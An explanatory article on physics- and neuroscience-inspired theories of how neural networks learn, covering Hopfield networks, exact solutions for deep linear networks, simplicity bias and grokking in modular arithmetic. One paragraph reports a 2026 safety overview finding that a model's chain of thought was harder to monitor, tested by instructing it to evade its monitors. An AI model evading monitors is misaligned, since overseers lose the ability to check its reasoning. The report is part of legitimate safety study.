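# Physics-inspired approaches to understanding trained neural networks

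## Why physicists and neuroscientists study neural networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, and most of today's well-known AI systems, from image generators to chatbots, run on one. Engineers start with random numbers in the function and use a training procedure to adjust them on examples until the output is good enough. They do not write the rules by which the network recognises a face or completes a sentence. The result often works very well, but nobody can say in general why. Physicists have studied such networks since the 1980s with the methods they use on magnets and gases, and neuroscientists have applied methods they first developed for brains. Both build small networks that they fully control, measure them throughout training, and look for simple laws that might also hold in large ones.

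### Neurons, weights and training

A unit, or artificial neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A network may have a few dozen weights or trillions, the current upper end according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024).

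Training needs a number that measures the network's error, the loss. For a network that predicts a quantity, the loss can be the squared difference between its output and the right answer. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and ∇L for the list of the loss's derivatives, one per weight. Each derivative measures how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For example, a network might multiply its input by a single weight w and have one training example, with input 2 and correct output 6, so the right weight is 3. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The derivative is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the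 weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the error drops to 5.76. The next step takes the weight to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Training a large model repeats this kind of step many times, adjusting all the weights at once. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the derivatives by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers.

When a trained network processes an input, each unit takes a value, and the pattern of these values is the network's representation of the input. Two photographs of rabbits may have almost no pixels in common and still produce similar patterns in the later layers. Much of the research on trained networks is about what representations encode, when they form during training, and whether the network uses them.

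The transformer is the design behind current large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and alternates two operations on these lists. In the attention step, each position takes in information from earlier positions, weighted by their contents. In the feedforward step, a small network transforms the list at each position separately. After many rounds, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

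### In what sense a trained network is a black box

Few scientists have as much access to what they study as those who study neural networks. An experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value at every step of training, and can repeat the run with one thing changed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system as having four parts, all of them explicit: the architecture, the data, the task (which fixes the loss) and the learning rule, together with its starting weights. It therefore disputes the common description of neural networks as black boxes, which suggests that something inside them is hidden.

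Simon and colleagues argue that trained networks are hard to understand because they are complex. The four parts interact nonlinearly, and a network may have billions of weights, each of which alters the effect of the others when it changes. The data are complex too, and although anyone can look at each picture in a training set, nobody has a compact description of what the pictures have in common. They invite the reader to write down a formula that tells dogs from cats using only pixel values. People train networks because such formulas are so hard to write.

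This is right for whoever trains the network, but less true for everybody else, since companies often publish neither the weights nor the training data of their largest models. In *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI*, from the School of Humanities and Sciences at Stanford, the university's physicist Surya Ganguli complains of growing secrecy around the leading companies. So academic researchers have two reasons to work on small networks, which they can both solve and inspect in full.

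### What physicists bring

Physicists usually study a complicated system by starting with a toy model, a simplified system that keeps the phenomenon of interest and that they can solve or fully measure. The Ising model, for example, represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. Although real magnets are more complicated, the model explains why they lose their magnetism above a certain temperature.

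In the lecture *Natural Science of Artificial Intelligence for Trustworthy and Energy-Efficient AI*, Hidenori Tanaka compares the present state of AI with steam engines before thermodynamics and gives a toy model for image generators. The network is trained on pictures of a red circle, a red triangle and a blue circle, then asked for a blue triangle, which it has never seen. Because known rules generate this synthetic data, the experimenter knows exactly what there was to learn and what the training set lacked. With photographs from the internet, nobody could be sure that the training set contained no blue triangles.

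Physicists also often take limits, letting some quantity grow without bound because this makes the mathematics easier. A litre of water contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, and a theory that assumes infinitely many describes it extremely well. The corresponding limit for neural networks is infinite width, where the number of units in each layer grows without bound. Simon and colleagues report that an infinitely wide network's internal features either stay frozen during training (lazy learning) or adapt to the task (rich learning), depending on how the initial weights and the learning rate scale with width. Both limits are mathematically sound, but only the rich one helps much in explaining how networks acquire representations. Real networks are finite, so experiments have to establish how closely each limit describes them.

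The freezing of water is an example of a phase transition. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter sets. The order parameter is a measured quantity that indicates which phase the system is in. For freezing, it can be a measure of how regularly the molecules are arranged, which is zero in the liquid and jumps at 0 °C under normal pressure. The molecules and the forces between them are the same one degree above that point as one degree below, so studying two or three molecules would not reveal the transition. The jump is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In a cluster of a few hundred molecules, the change spreads over a range of temperatures.

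In a network, the control parameter might be the number of training examples or their diversity. The order parameter is harder to find. Asked in Physics Today about claims that abilities "emerge" in large models, the Princeton physicist William Bialek responded, "what's the order parameter, and what is it that's emerged?" A test score that rises sharply during training is not enough to establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense. One should be able to name the quantity that changes and the critical value at which it does so, and to show that the change gets sharper as the system grows. Neural network researchers often use the term more loosely.

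*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) matches concepts in deep learning to concepts in physics. The loss corresponds to energy, and the weights correspond to the microscopic parts of a material, such as the spins in a magnet. The randomness in training, which comes from computing each step on a small sample of the data, corresponds to temperature. Huang and Deng caution that the loss is not a physical energy, because it changes with the data. The training noise also varies with the values of the weights and the direction in which they change, so a network need not settle into the kind of equilibrium that textbook statistical physics assumes. The change from lazy to rich learning resembles a phase transition, but they say that whether it is truly sharp depends on the model. These analogies are useful for suggesting what to measure in a network,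 but only the measurements can show whether they hold.

### What neuroscientists bring

To learn how an animal makes a decision, a neuroscientist records the activity of its neurons, silences or stimulates some of them, and compares the results with what the animal does. The same methods work on artificial neural networks and are easier to apply there. Tanaka's slides cite a brain recording of roughly 10,000 neurons, whereas an experimenter can record every unit in an artificial network and rerun the same input with a single value changed. Intervening matters as much as recording, because a pattern of activity may follow the colour of an object perfectly and still play no part in the network's answer. Experimenters can test whether it does by altering the pattern and watching the output.

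Neural networks also resemble brains in some ways. Simon and colleagues note that cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, as do units in convolutional networks, which are used for image recognition. They add that how closely brains and networks match remains controversial. One reason for doubt is that networks learn by backpropagation, which Sara Solla of Northwestern University told Physics Today is a totally unrealistic mechanism for a real brain. It is therefore safer to apply neuroscience's methods to neural networks than to assume its conclusions about brains hold for them.

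### From Hopfield to the 2024 Nobel Prize

The link between physics and neural networks is older than the current boom. The perceptron, an early learning machine from the 1950s, could sort simple images, but for some tasks no setting of its connections worked, and the field stalled. In 1982 John Hopfield, a condensed-matter physicist, reasoned that many properties of large systems do not depend on the small details. All materials carry sound, for example, whatever the exact forces between their atoms, and Hopfield thought memory might be similarly independent of small details.

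His network, which he simulated with 30 to 100 neurons, had each neuron either firing (1) or silent (0) and connected to all the others. The connections could be positive or negative, which made the model equivalent to a spin glass, a magnetic material whose parts pull one another in conflicting directions. Such a system has an energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ is the state of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j (the same in both directions), and the sum runs over all i and j that differ. A neuron changes its state only if that lowers the energy, so the network must eventually come to rest in a local minimum. Hopfield chose the connections so that these minima were the memories he wanted to store: for each memory, he strengthened the connection between two neurons that agree in it and weakened the connection between two that differ. Given a damaged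 version of a memory as its starting state, the network will usually restore the rest. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) compares recall to rolling downhill. No single place in the network holds the memory; it is spread over all the connections, along with all the others.

After Hopfield, physicists asked how many patterns such a network could store. In 1985, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that a large Hopfield network recalls random patterns well at loads up to about 0.14 patterns per neuron, beyond which recall collapses abruptly. This is a true phase transition. The control parameter is the load, and the order parameter is the overlap between the network's final state and the memory it should have recalled. In 1988, Elizabeth Gardner dropped Hopfield's storage rule and asked what fraction of all possible weight settings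 would store a given set of patterns, and at what load that fraction shrinks to zero. For a single unit and random patterns, that limit is two patterns per incoming connection. Her approach made it possible to calculate what a network could do under the best possible training without following any training process.

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski extended Hopfield's model into the Boltzmann machine. It sometimes jumps to a higher energy, as a physical system does at nonzero temperature, and it has hidden units that capture regularities in the data rather than encoding the data directly. It was too slow for most practical uses. Hinton also worked with David Rumelhart on backpropagation, which became the standard method for training neural networks. Hopfield and Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning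 with artificial neural networks" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, 2024).

### Who does the work now

NTT Research (2025), the Silicon Valley research arm of the Japanese telecommunications firm NTT, launched its Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group on 10 April 2025. Tanaka leads the group, and Maya Okawa and Ekdeep Singh Lubana were the other core members at launch. It works with Harvard University's Center for Brain Science. The announcement lists three aims. The first is to understand the mechanisms of AI well enough to build ethics into it, rather than patch its behaviour by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) as developers do now. The second is to create controllable settings, like those in experimental physics, and observe step by step how AI learns and predicts. The third is to repair trust between AI and its human operators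 through better operations and data control.

A press release is evidence of what a group wants to do. The aim of controllable experiments describes a method, so it can be checked against the group's papers, but the aim concerning trust has no stated measure of success. By July 2026, the group's research had moved closer to large language models, according to NTT Research's *How Do AI Systems Form Beliefs, Organize Knowledge, Learn More Efficiently* (2026). Its papers at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning examined how such models organise emotions, how examples in a prompt and direct changes to internal activity shift a model's "beliefs", and how several models debating each other reach a biased consensus.

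The academic counterpart is the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, which Ganguli directs. It began in 2025 and has 17 principal investigators from physics, computer science, mathematics and neuroscience. The Simons Foundation says collaborations of this kind receive up to $2 million a year for four years, with a possible three-year extension. Its members plan to treat AI as a complex physical system and find out how the structure of data, the architecture and the learning dynamics (how weights, representations and behaviour change during training) together produce abilities such as reasoning.

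Simon and 13 colleagues propose the name "learning mechanics" for the theory they hope for. It should make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, and its limits should be explicit. They expect it to describe averages and other coarse statistics of training, much as a theory of gases gives the pressure without following each molecule. Whether such a theory can extend to the largest models is disputed.

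These groups overlap a good deal. Ganguli has written papers with Tanaka, and Daniel Kunin, a lead author of the learning mechanics paper, has written papers with both. Agreement between the groups on what is promising should therefore count for less than agreement between independent groups.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues divide the study of networks into three levels. The physics of a network concerns general quantities, such as how fast the loss falls or how representations change in training. Its psychology concerns the capabilities, personality and goals that can be observed from outside. Biology, the level between these two, is their term for mechanistic interpretability, which takes a trained network apart to try to find the mechanisms that produce its behaviour.

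The field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanism. Most of its researchers assume that a network's activity encodes meaningful variables ("features"), that successive layers combine features in structured "circuits", and that the circuits together carry out an algorithm a person could at least partly follow. They also commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activity, that a mechanism is located in an identifiable part of the network, and that only a few features matter for any one input. Each of these assumptions may hold for some networks but not others.

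Mechanistic interpretability and a physics of learning would complement each other. Interpretability research has found many interpretable mechanisms in large models, but it is still largely qualitative and relies on human judgement about what a feature means. A physics of learning would be quantitative and, for the same reason, would not by itself be enough to determine whether a direction of activity represents honesty or the colour blue. But it could explain when the assumptions of interpretability hold, and why a mechanism forms in training at all.

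The pressing safety question in 2026 is how much developers can rely on the psychological level alone. They monitor their models largely through behaviour and the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT‑6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the company judged Astra better aligned overall. It still concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading what it writes.

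## Deep linear networks: learning in stages, solved exactly

A network's loss often stays almost flat for a long stretch of training and then drops steeply, and the network learns some regularities in its data much earlier than others. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training of deep linear networks, a family of toy models, and derived an exact formula for when such a network learns each regularity. Simon and colleagues compare these networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which are simple enough to solve on paper and give physicists much of their intuition about more complicated systems.

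### A linear network whose training is nonlinear

In a deep linear network, each unit passes on its weighted sum as it is, without the nonlinear function of an ordinary unit. With two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, its output for an input x is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

The product of two matrices is a single matrix, so a network with one layer of weights can compute everything that this one can. Linear networks are too limited for tasks such as recognising faces, but depth still changes how they reach a solution during training.

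The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output, joined by two weights b and c. Suppose the right output is s times the input. The network's output is bc times the input, so the loss is ½(s − bc)². Its derivative with respect to b is −c(s − bc), so gradient descent changes b at a rate proportional to c and, by symmetry, c at a rate proportional to b. If both weights are close to zero, neither changes quickly, however large the error s − bc is. If both are exactly zero, they do not change at all. This point is a saddle, where the loss is flat but falls if b and c grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. A network with a single weight w has no such point, because the derivative of its loss is −(s − w), which depends only on the error.

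### Modes and singular values

A realistic network has many inputs and outputs, and the theory breaks its task into independent parts. Take four living things and seven properties:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
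| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network receives an item's name and has to produce that item's column. Each item has one property that all four items share, one that it shares with the other animal or plant, and one of its own.

The singular value decomposition splits any such table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and its singular value s measures how much of the table the pair accounts for. Here, one mode is shared by all four items, one separates the animals from the plants, one separates the canary from the salmon, and one separates the oak from the rose.

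The singular values follow from counting shared properties. Each item shares three properties with itself, two with the other member of its group and one with each member of the other group. For the mode that treats all items alike, the sum is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the singular value is its square root, √7. For animals against plants, the overlaps with the other group count as negative, so the sum is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 and the singular value is √3. Canary against salmon and oak against rose each give 3 − 2 = 1, so both singular values are 1. The squares 7, 3, 1 and 1 add up to 12, the number of ones in the table, so the first mode accounts for seven twelfths of what there is to learn.

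### When the network learns each mode

Suppose that each mode has a channel of its own through the hidden layer, with strength b in the first layer of weights and c in the second. The mode's strength in the output is a = bc, and training should raise a to s. As in the smallest network, gradient descent gives

τ db/dt = c(s − bc)

τ dc/dt = b(s − bc)

Time t counts passes through the training data, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Under these equations b² and c² grow at the same rate, so their difference never changes. Saxe and colleagues obtain this from Noether's theorem, which in physics links conserved quantities such as energy to symmetries. The symmetry here is that doubling b and halving c leaves the output as it was. If b and c both start near zero, they therefore stay nearly equal. With b = c, both b² and c² equal a, and the product rule gives

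τ da/dt = c²(s − a) + b²(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

The right-hand side is tiny while a is close to zero, largest when a is half of s, and tiny again as a approaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts from the initial strength a₀:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Setting a to s/2 gives the half-learning time:

t = τ ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

The logarithm varies slowly, so the time is roughly inversely proportional to s. For the four living things:

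| Mode | Singular value | Half-learning time, a₀ = 0.001 | Half-learning time, a₀ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items alike | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ | 2.79τ |
| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ | 4.15τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45τ | 6.91τ |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45τ | 6.91τ |

The network learns the broad distinctions before the fine ones. Each strength takes about 2.2τ/s to rise from 10% to 90% of s, whatever its starting value, so smaller initial weights lengthen the wait before each rise but not the rise itself. The stages still overlap at a₀ = 0.001 but are separate at a₀ = 0.000001, where the squared error, summed over the table, falls in steps from 12 to 5, then to 2, then to 0. The steps become perfectly sharp, relative to the length of training, only as the initial weights approach zero.

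The stages come from depth. With a single layer of weights, each mode follows τ da/dt = s − a, so a network that starts from zero has learned half of every mode by time 0.69τ, whether the mode is strong or weak.

The formula for two layers rests on four assumptions:

- The inputs are whitened, that is, uncorrelated with one another and of equal variance. In the example this holds exactly, because each item has its own input unit.
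- The learning rate is small, well below 1/s for the strongest mode.
- The two layers start out aligned, so that the second layer reads each channel as the same mode that the first layer sends into it. Otherwise the modes compete for hidden units.
- Both layers start with small and nearly equal strengths.

Small random weights satisfy the last two approximately. In the 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations that started from such weights. They trained two networks, one linear and one whose hidden units applied a nonlinear function, tanh, on 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both, though competition between modes and the nonlinearity delayed learning somewhat. They warned that the agreement in the nonlinear case probably depended on the task. Small inputs pass through tanh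 almost unchanged, so the tanh network is nearly linear early in training, and the formula should become less accurate once the network is no longer close to linear.

The last assumption also rules out much of current practice. The solution does not describe the fine-tuning of a large model, because a pretrained network does not start with small weights. Large random initial weights also violate the assumption, and they tend to put the network in the lazy regime, in which representations barely change.

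### Temporary and permanent errors

The network's prediction for one property of one item is a sum over modes, and the terms can have opposite signs. For example, one item in four flies, so the first mode raises the prediction for "flies" to 0.25 for every item. One animal in two flies, so the second mode raises it to 0.5 for the canary and the salmon. Only the third mode separates the two, adding 0.5 for the canary and subtracting 0.5 for the salmon. If the stages are fully separate, the salmon's value goes from 0 to 0.25 to 0.5 and back to 0. With a₀ = 0.001 the stages overlap, and the value peaks at about 0.38 near t = 2.6τ.

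No training example paired the salmon with flying. The total error falls throughout, because the other entries improve by more than this one worsens. The total error alone would therefore not show that this prediction was getting worse.

Such an error can also become permanent. A linear network with N hidden units ends up learning only the N strongest modes, so one with two hidden units would stop at 0.5 and never distinguish the canary from the salmon. This would be the best solution its size allows, not a bad local minimum, since a deep linear network has none under squared loss. Huang and Deng note that this guarantee does not extend to cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. They add that in networks of more than three layers, some saddles have no direction in which the loss surface curves downwards, which may make them harder for gradient descent to leave.

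Stopping training early has a similar effect. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) points out that training ends when the computing budget runs out, and the final model lacks whatever had not yet emerged.

Noise sets a third limit. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, hid a category of Kₒ items and K_f features in a larger table of Nₒ items and N_f features. A feature of the category appears in its members with probability p, and everything else appears with a lower probability q. How well the network recovers the category depends on a single number, which they call its coherence:

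C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all. Above 1, it learns the category better as C increases. This is a transition in which C is the control parameter and the match between the learned category and the true one is the order parameter. Even a small category can exceed the threshold. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26 when the first factor is 1, so the network learns it.

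### The comparison with children

The 2018 paper is mainly about how children learn what kinds of things there are. Psychologists have long reported that young children make broad distinctions before fine ones, that long periods with little change can end in an abrupt reorganisation, and that children sometimes hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. In 2004, Timothy Rogers and McClelland had trained a nonlinear network on animals and plants. Its representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one species from another.

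Saxe and colleagues derived this observation mathematically. They generated data with a simple imitation of evolution. Each feature starts at the root of a family tree, present or absent with equal chance, and flips with a small probability along every branch. In such data, broader splits always have larger singular values, so a deep linear network must learn them before finer ones. If every branch splits into the same number of new ones, the time the network needs to learn a level grows exponentially with the level's distance from the root. The derivation also accounts for children's errors. A child's belief that worms have bones would correspond to the network's prediction that salmon can fly, because the child is generalising over animals and has yet to correct for worms.

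The theory also covers how children generalize a new fact. A young child who learns that a canary has some unfamiliar property may extend it to very distantly related creatures, while an older child extends it only to close relatives. In the model, how strongly a property extends from one item to another depends on how similar their hidden representations are. For the four living things, a network that has learned only the first mode extends a new property of the canary to all the others at full strength. After the second mode, the property still extends to the salmon at full strength, but to the oak at only 0.21. By the end of training, the strengths are 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak.

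The broad-to-fine order seems to conflict with a well-known finding that children and adults do best in naming tasks with categories of middle breadth, such as "bird", and less well with "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues reply that naming studies usually involve older children, while the evidence for the broad-to-fine order comes largely from infants who cannot yet speak. But people also often learn the middle level first in experiments with artificial categories, where the experimenter controls how often each item appears. Saxe and colleagues show that the linear network would do the same if items from different middle categories were actively dissimilar rather than just unrelated, because the middle level would then have the largest singular values.

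The theory can now accommodate either order, depending on the similarities one assumes, so a strict test would need the singular values of what children actually encounter. The comparison is also qualitative, covering only the order of events and the shape of curves, and several other theories of development have been proposed to explain the same facts. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model captures very little of semantic cognition, since it cannot handle context, causal reasoning or the roles that things play in an event.

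### What carries over to nonlinear networks

The broadest finding that still holds is that networks tend to learn simple functions first, which is called simplicity bias. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of training dynamics, reviews the evidence. Maria Refinetti and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks first use differences between the average members of each class, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and then more complicated statistics. Nora Belrose and colleagues found the same progression on real data in 2024, and language models go through comparable stages.

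*Position* also raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in nature or in the data people collect. We can't use the linear model to tell whether simplicity or frequency is responsible. The mode that treats all living things alike has the largest singular value partly because it covers every item in the table, so in that example the simplest pattern is also the most frequent one.

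In the four-item network, the state in which the network has learned only the first mode is a saddle, and so is the state in which it has learned only the first two. Training from small weights stays near one saddle for a while, then moves to the next, adding one mode each time. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes this saddle-to-saddle dynamics as a sequence of plateaus and sharp drops in which the network's complexity increases. Researchers have proved it for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear ones on particular data. Proving it for the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, was still an open problem when that paper appeared.

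*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a common framework for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. It defines a simple function as one that a network can express with few hidden units, which can be neurons, image filters or attention heads. In linear networks, a simple function is one with few modes.

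*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens between drops in the loss when a two-layer network is trained. Most neurons are dormant at first, with weights close to zero. During a plateau, these weights slowly turn towards useful directions. Then one neuron's weights grow rapidly, the network learns a feature, and the loss falls. The paper also applies its method to networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. These networks represent numbers by waves of different frequencies and learn the waves in decreasing order of strength, much as the linear network learns its modes.

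### Where the linear picture fails

Singular values measure only how each input, taken alone, correlates with each output, but many tasks depend on combinations of inputs. For example, neither of two switches' positions alone helps predict whether the positions differ. All the singular values of this task are zero, so a linear network would never learn it. Nonlinear networks can learn such tasks, though the order in which they learn them follows other rules. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* orders these targets by their leap, roughly the largest number of new inputs that the network has to combine at once. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ has a leap of 1 because the network can learn x₁ first and then build on it, while x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3 because all three inputs must be combined at once. The paper conjectures that training time grows as the number of inputs d to the power of the leap (or as d²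 if the leap is smaller than 2), and proves this for some functions and two-layer networks.

In deep nonlinear networks, the firm results mostly concern the first saddle. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied networks whose units output zero when their summed input is negative. Along the best direction for leaving the starting point, the largest singular value in the weights of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. In the sixteenth layer it is therefore at least twice as large, which is a mild preference for simple maps.

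Rawal and DeWeese calculated how long the first plateau lasts for smooth nonlinearities such as tanh. If the first two layers start with small weights of size ε, the time grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, as in the two-layer linear network. With three such layers it grows as 1/ε, and with four as 1/ε², so making the weights ten times smaller makes the plateau ten times longer with three layers and a hundred times longer with four. The exponent depends on how many layers start small, not on the total depth.

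They also found a case without stages. Their network outputs a single number, and the target is a sum of several nonlinear features. All the features leave the first saddle together, in fixed proportions. This is consistent with the linear theory, because a table with only one row has only one singular value. But it means that the separate features of a nonlinear task need not be separate modes, so one cannot predict the number of steps in the loss by counting features. The calculation goes only as far as the first escape, and it requires some correlation between the inputs and the output, which rules out the two switches.

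The order in which modes are learned should also depend on the training rule. Muon, a newer alternative to plain gradient descent, evens out the singular values of each weight update, which should reduce the strong modes' head start. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) discusses how simplicity bias in such training rules matters.

Whether a simplicity bias helps a network depends on the data, because the simplest pattern is not always the right one. A network that has to recognise cows may do well on its training pictures by detecting grass. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression. A more complex rule is worth learning only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. The theory predicts that a network relies on the shortcut when it has few examples and moves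 on to complex features when it has more. In some regimes less data is safer, because it keeps the network from learning complex but unreliable cues. Networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark where the experimenters knew which cues were shortcuts, but developers of large models usually do not know this about their own data.

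## Grokking: networks that generalise long after they have memorised

A network generalises if it gives correct answers on examples it never saw in training. Researchers measure this on a test set, which is data they hold back from training. Training and test accuracy usually improve over roughly the same period. In some small networks, however, test accuracy stays near the level of guessing long after the network has memorised every training example, then climbs to almost 100%. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported and named this behaviour. It differs from the plateaus of a deep linear network, where the training loss stalls as well. In grokking the training loss is already close to zero, so it is not obvious why the network keeps changing.

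### The original experiments

Power and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One operation was addition modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours. Each transformer received every number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. It trained on a random share of the table and had to predict the other entries. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that turn symbols into lists of numbers.

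Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network trained on half of the table's 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The test loss rose between steps 100 and 100,000, so by that measure the network was getting worse.

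The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. One experiment used a table of the results of combining two reorderings of five objects. When networks trained on around 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point less data increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% would multiply the time by five to eight. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

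Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, more than halved the data the network needed to generalise compared with most other changes to training. Power and colleagues left it out of the division run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Memorising does not always lead to generalising, though. For the operation x³ + xy² + y, the networks did not generalise within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

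### How a transformer adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, for 40,000 passes through the training data. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. They then worked out from the weights and activations how the trained network computes a sum.

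The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, for which trigonometry has a formula:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The attention and feedforward steps compute the products. For every candidate answer c, the last layer then computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network does this for several frequencies k and adds the results.

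Modulus 7 is small enough to work through by hand. With a = 3 and b = 6 the sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. The frequencies k = 1, 2 and 3 give these scores:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
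| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer, c = 2, would score only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding the other two frequencies raises this lead to 3.5, because the waves cancel everywhere except at c = 2. For modulus 113, a single frequency would give a lead of about 0.0015. The transformer used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. A good fit does not prove that the network depends on these waves, so Nanda and colleagues also tested the effect of deleting frequencies from the output. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss significantly, and deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They found broadly the same algorithm in networks with different depths, prime moduli and fractions of the data used for training.

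### Progress before the jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for it throughout the training run. They used two progress measures, which are quantities computed from a network's internals that change smoothly while a mechanism forms. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data with those five removed. A memorised table should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five barely affects it, but the circular algorithm cannot work without them.

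| Period | Passes | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During the 8,000 passes of circuit formation, the training and test curves barely move. The excluded loss rises because the network relies increasingly on the circular algorithm to answer the training examples. Test performance jumps only during cleanup, when weight decay removes the rest of the memorised table, which had been interfering with the answers to unseen pairs. The loss drops sharply as well, which suggests that the jump is not just an artefact of measuring accuracy. Researchers dispute whether some other sudden abilities are artefacts of the metric.

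Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained in 2023 why weight decay favours the algorithm. A memorised table needs weights for every entry, while the circular algorithm uses the same weights for all pairs, so it can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. They also predicted two new effects, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, lists as confirmed. In "semi-grokking", a network generalises late and only partially. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising and loses its good test score when training continues on too small a dataset.

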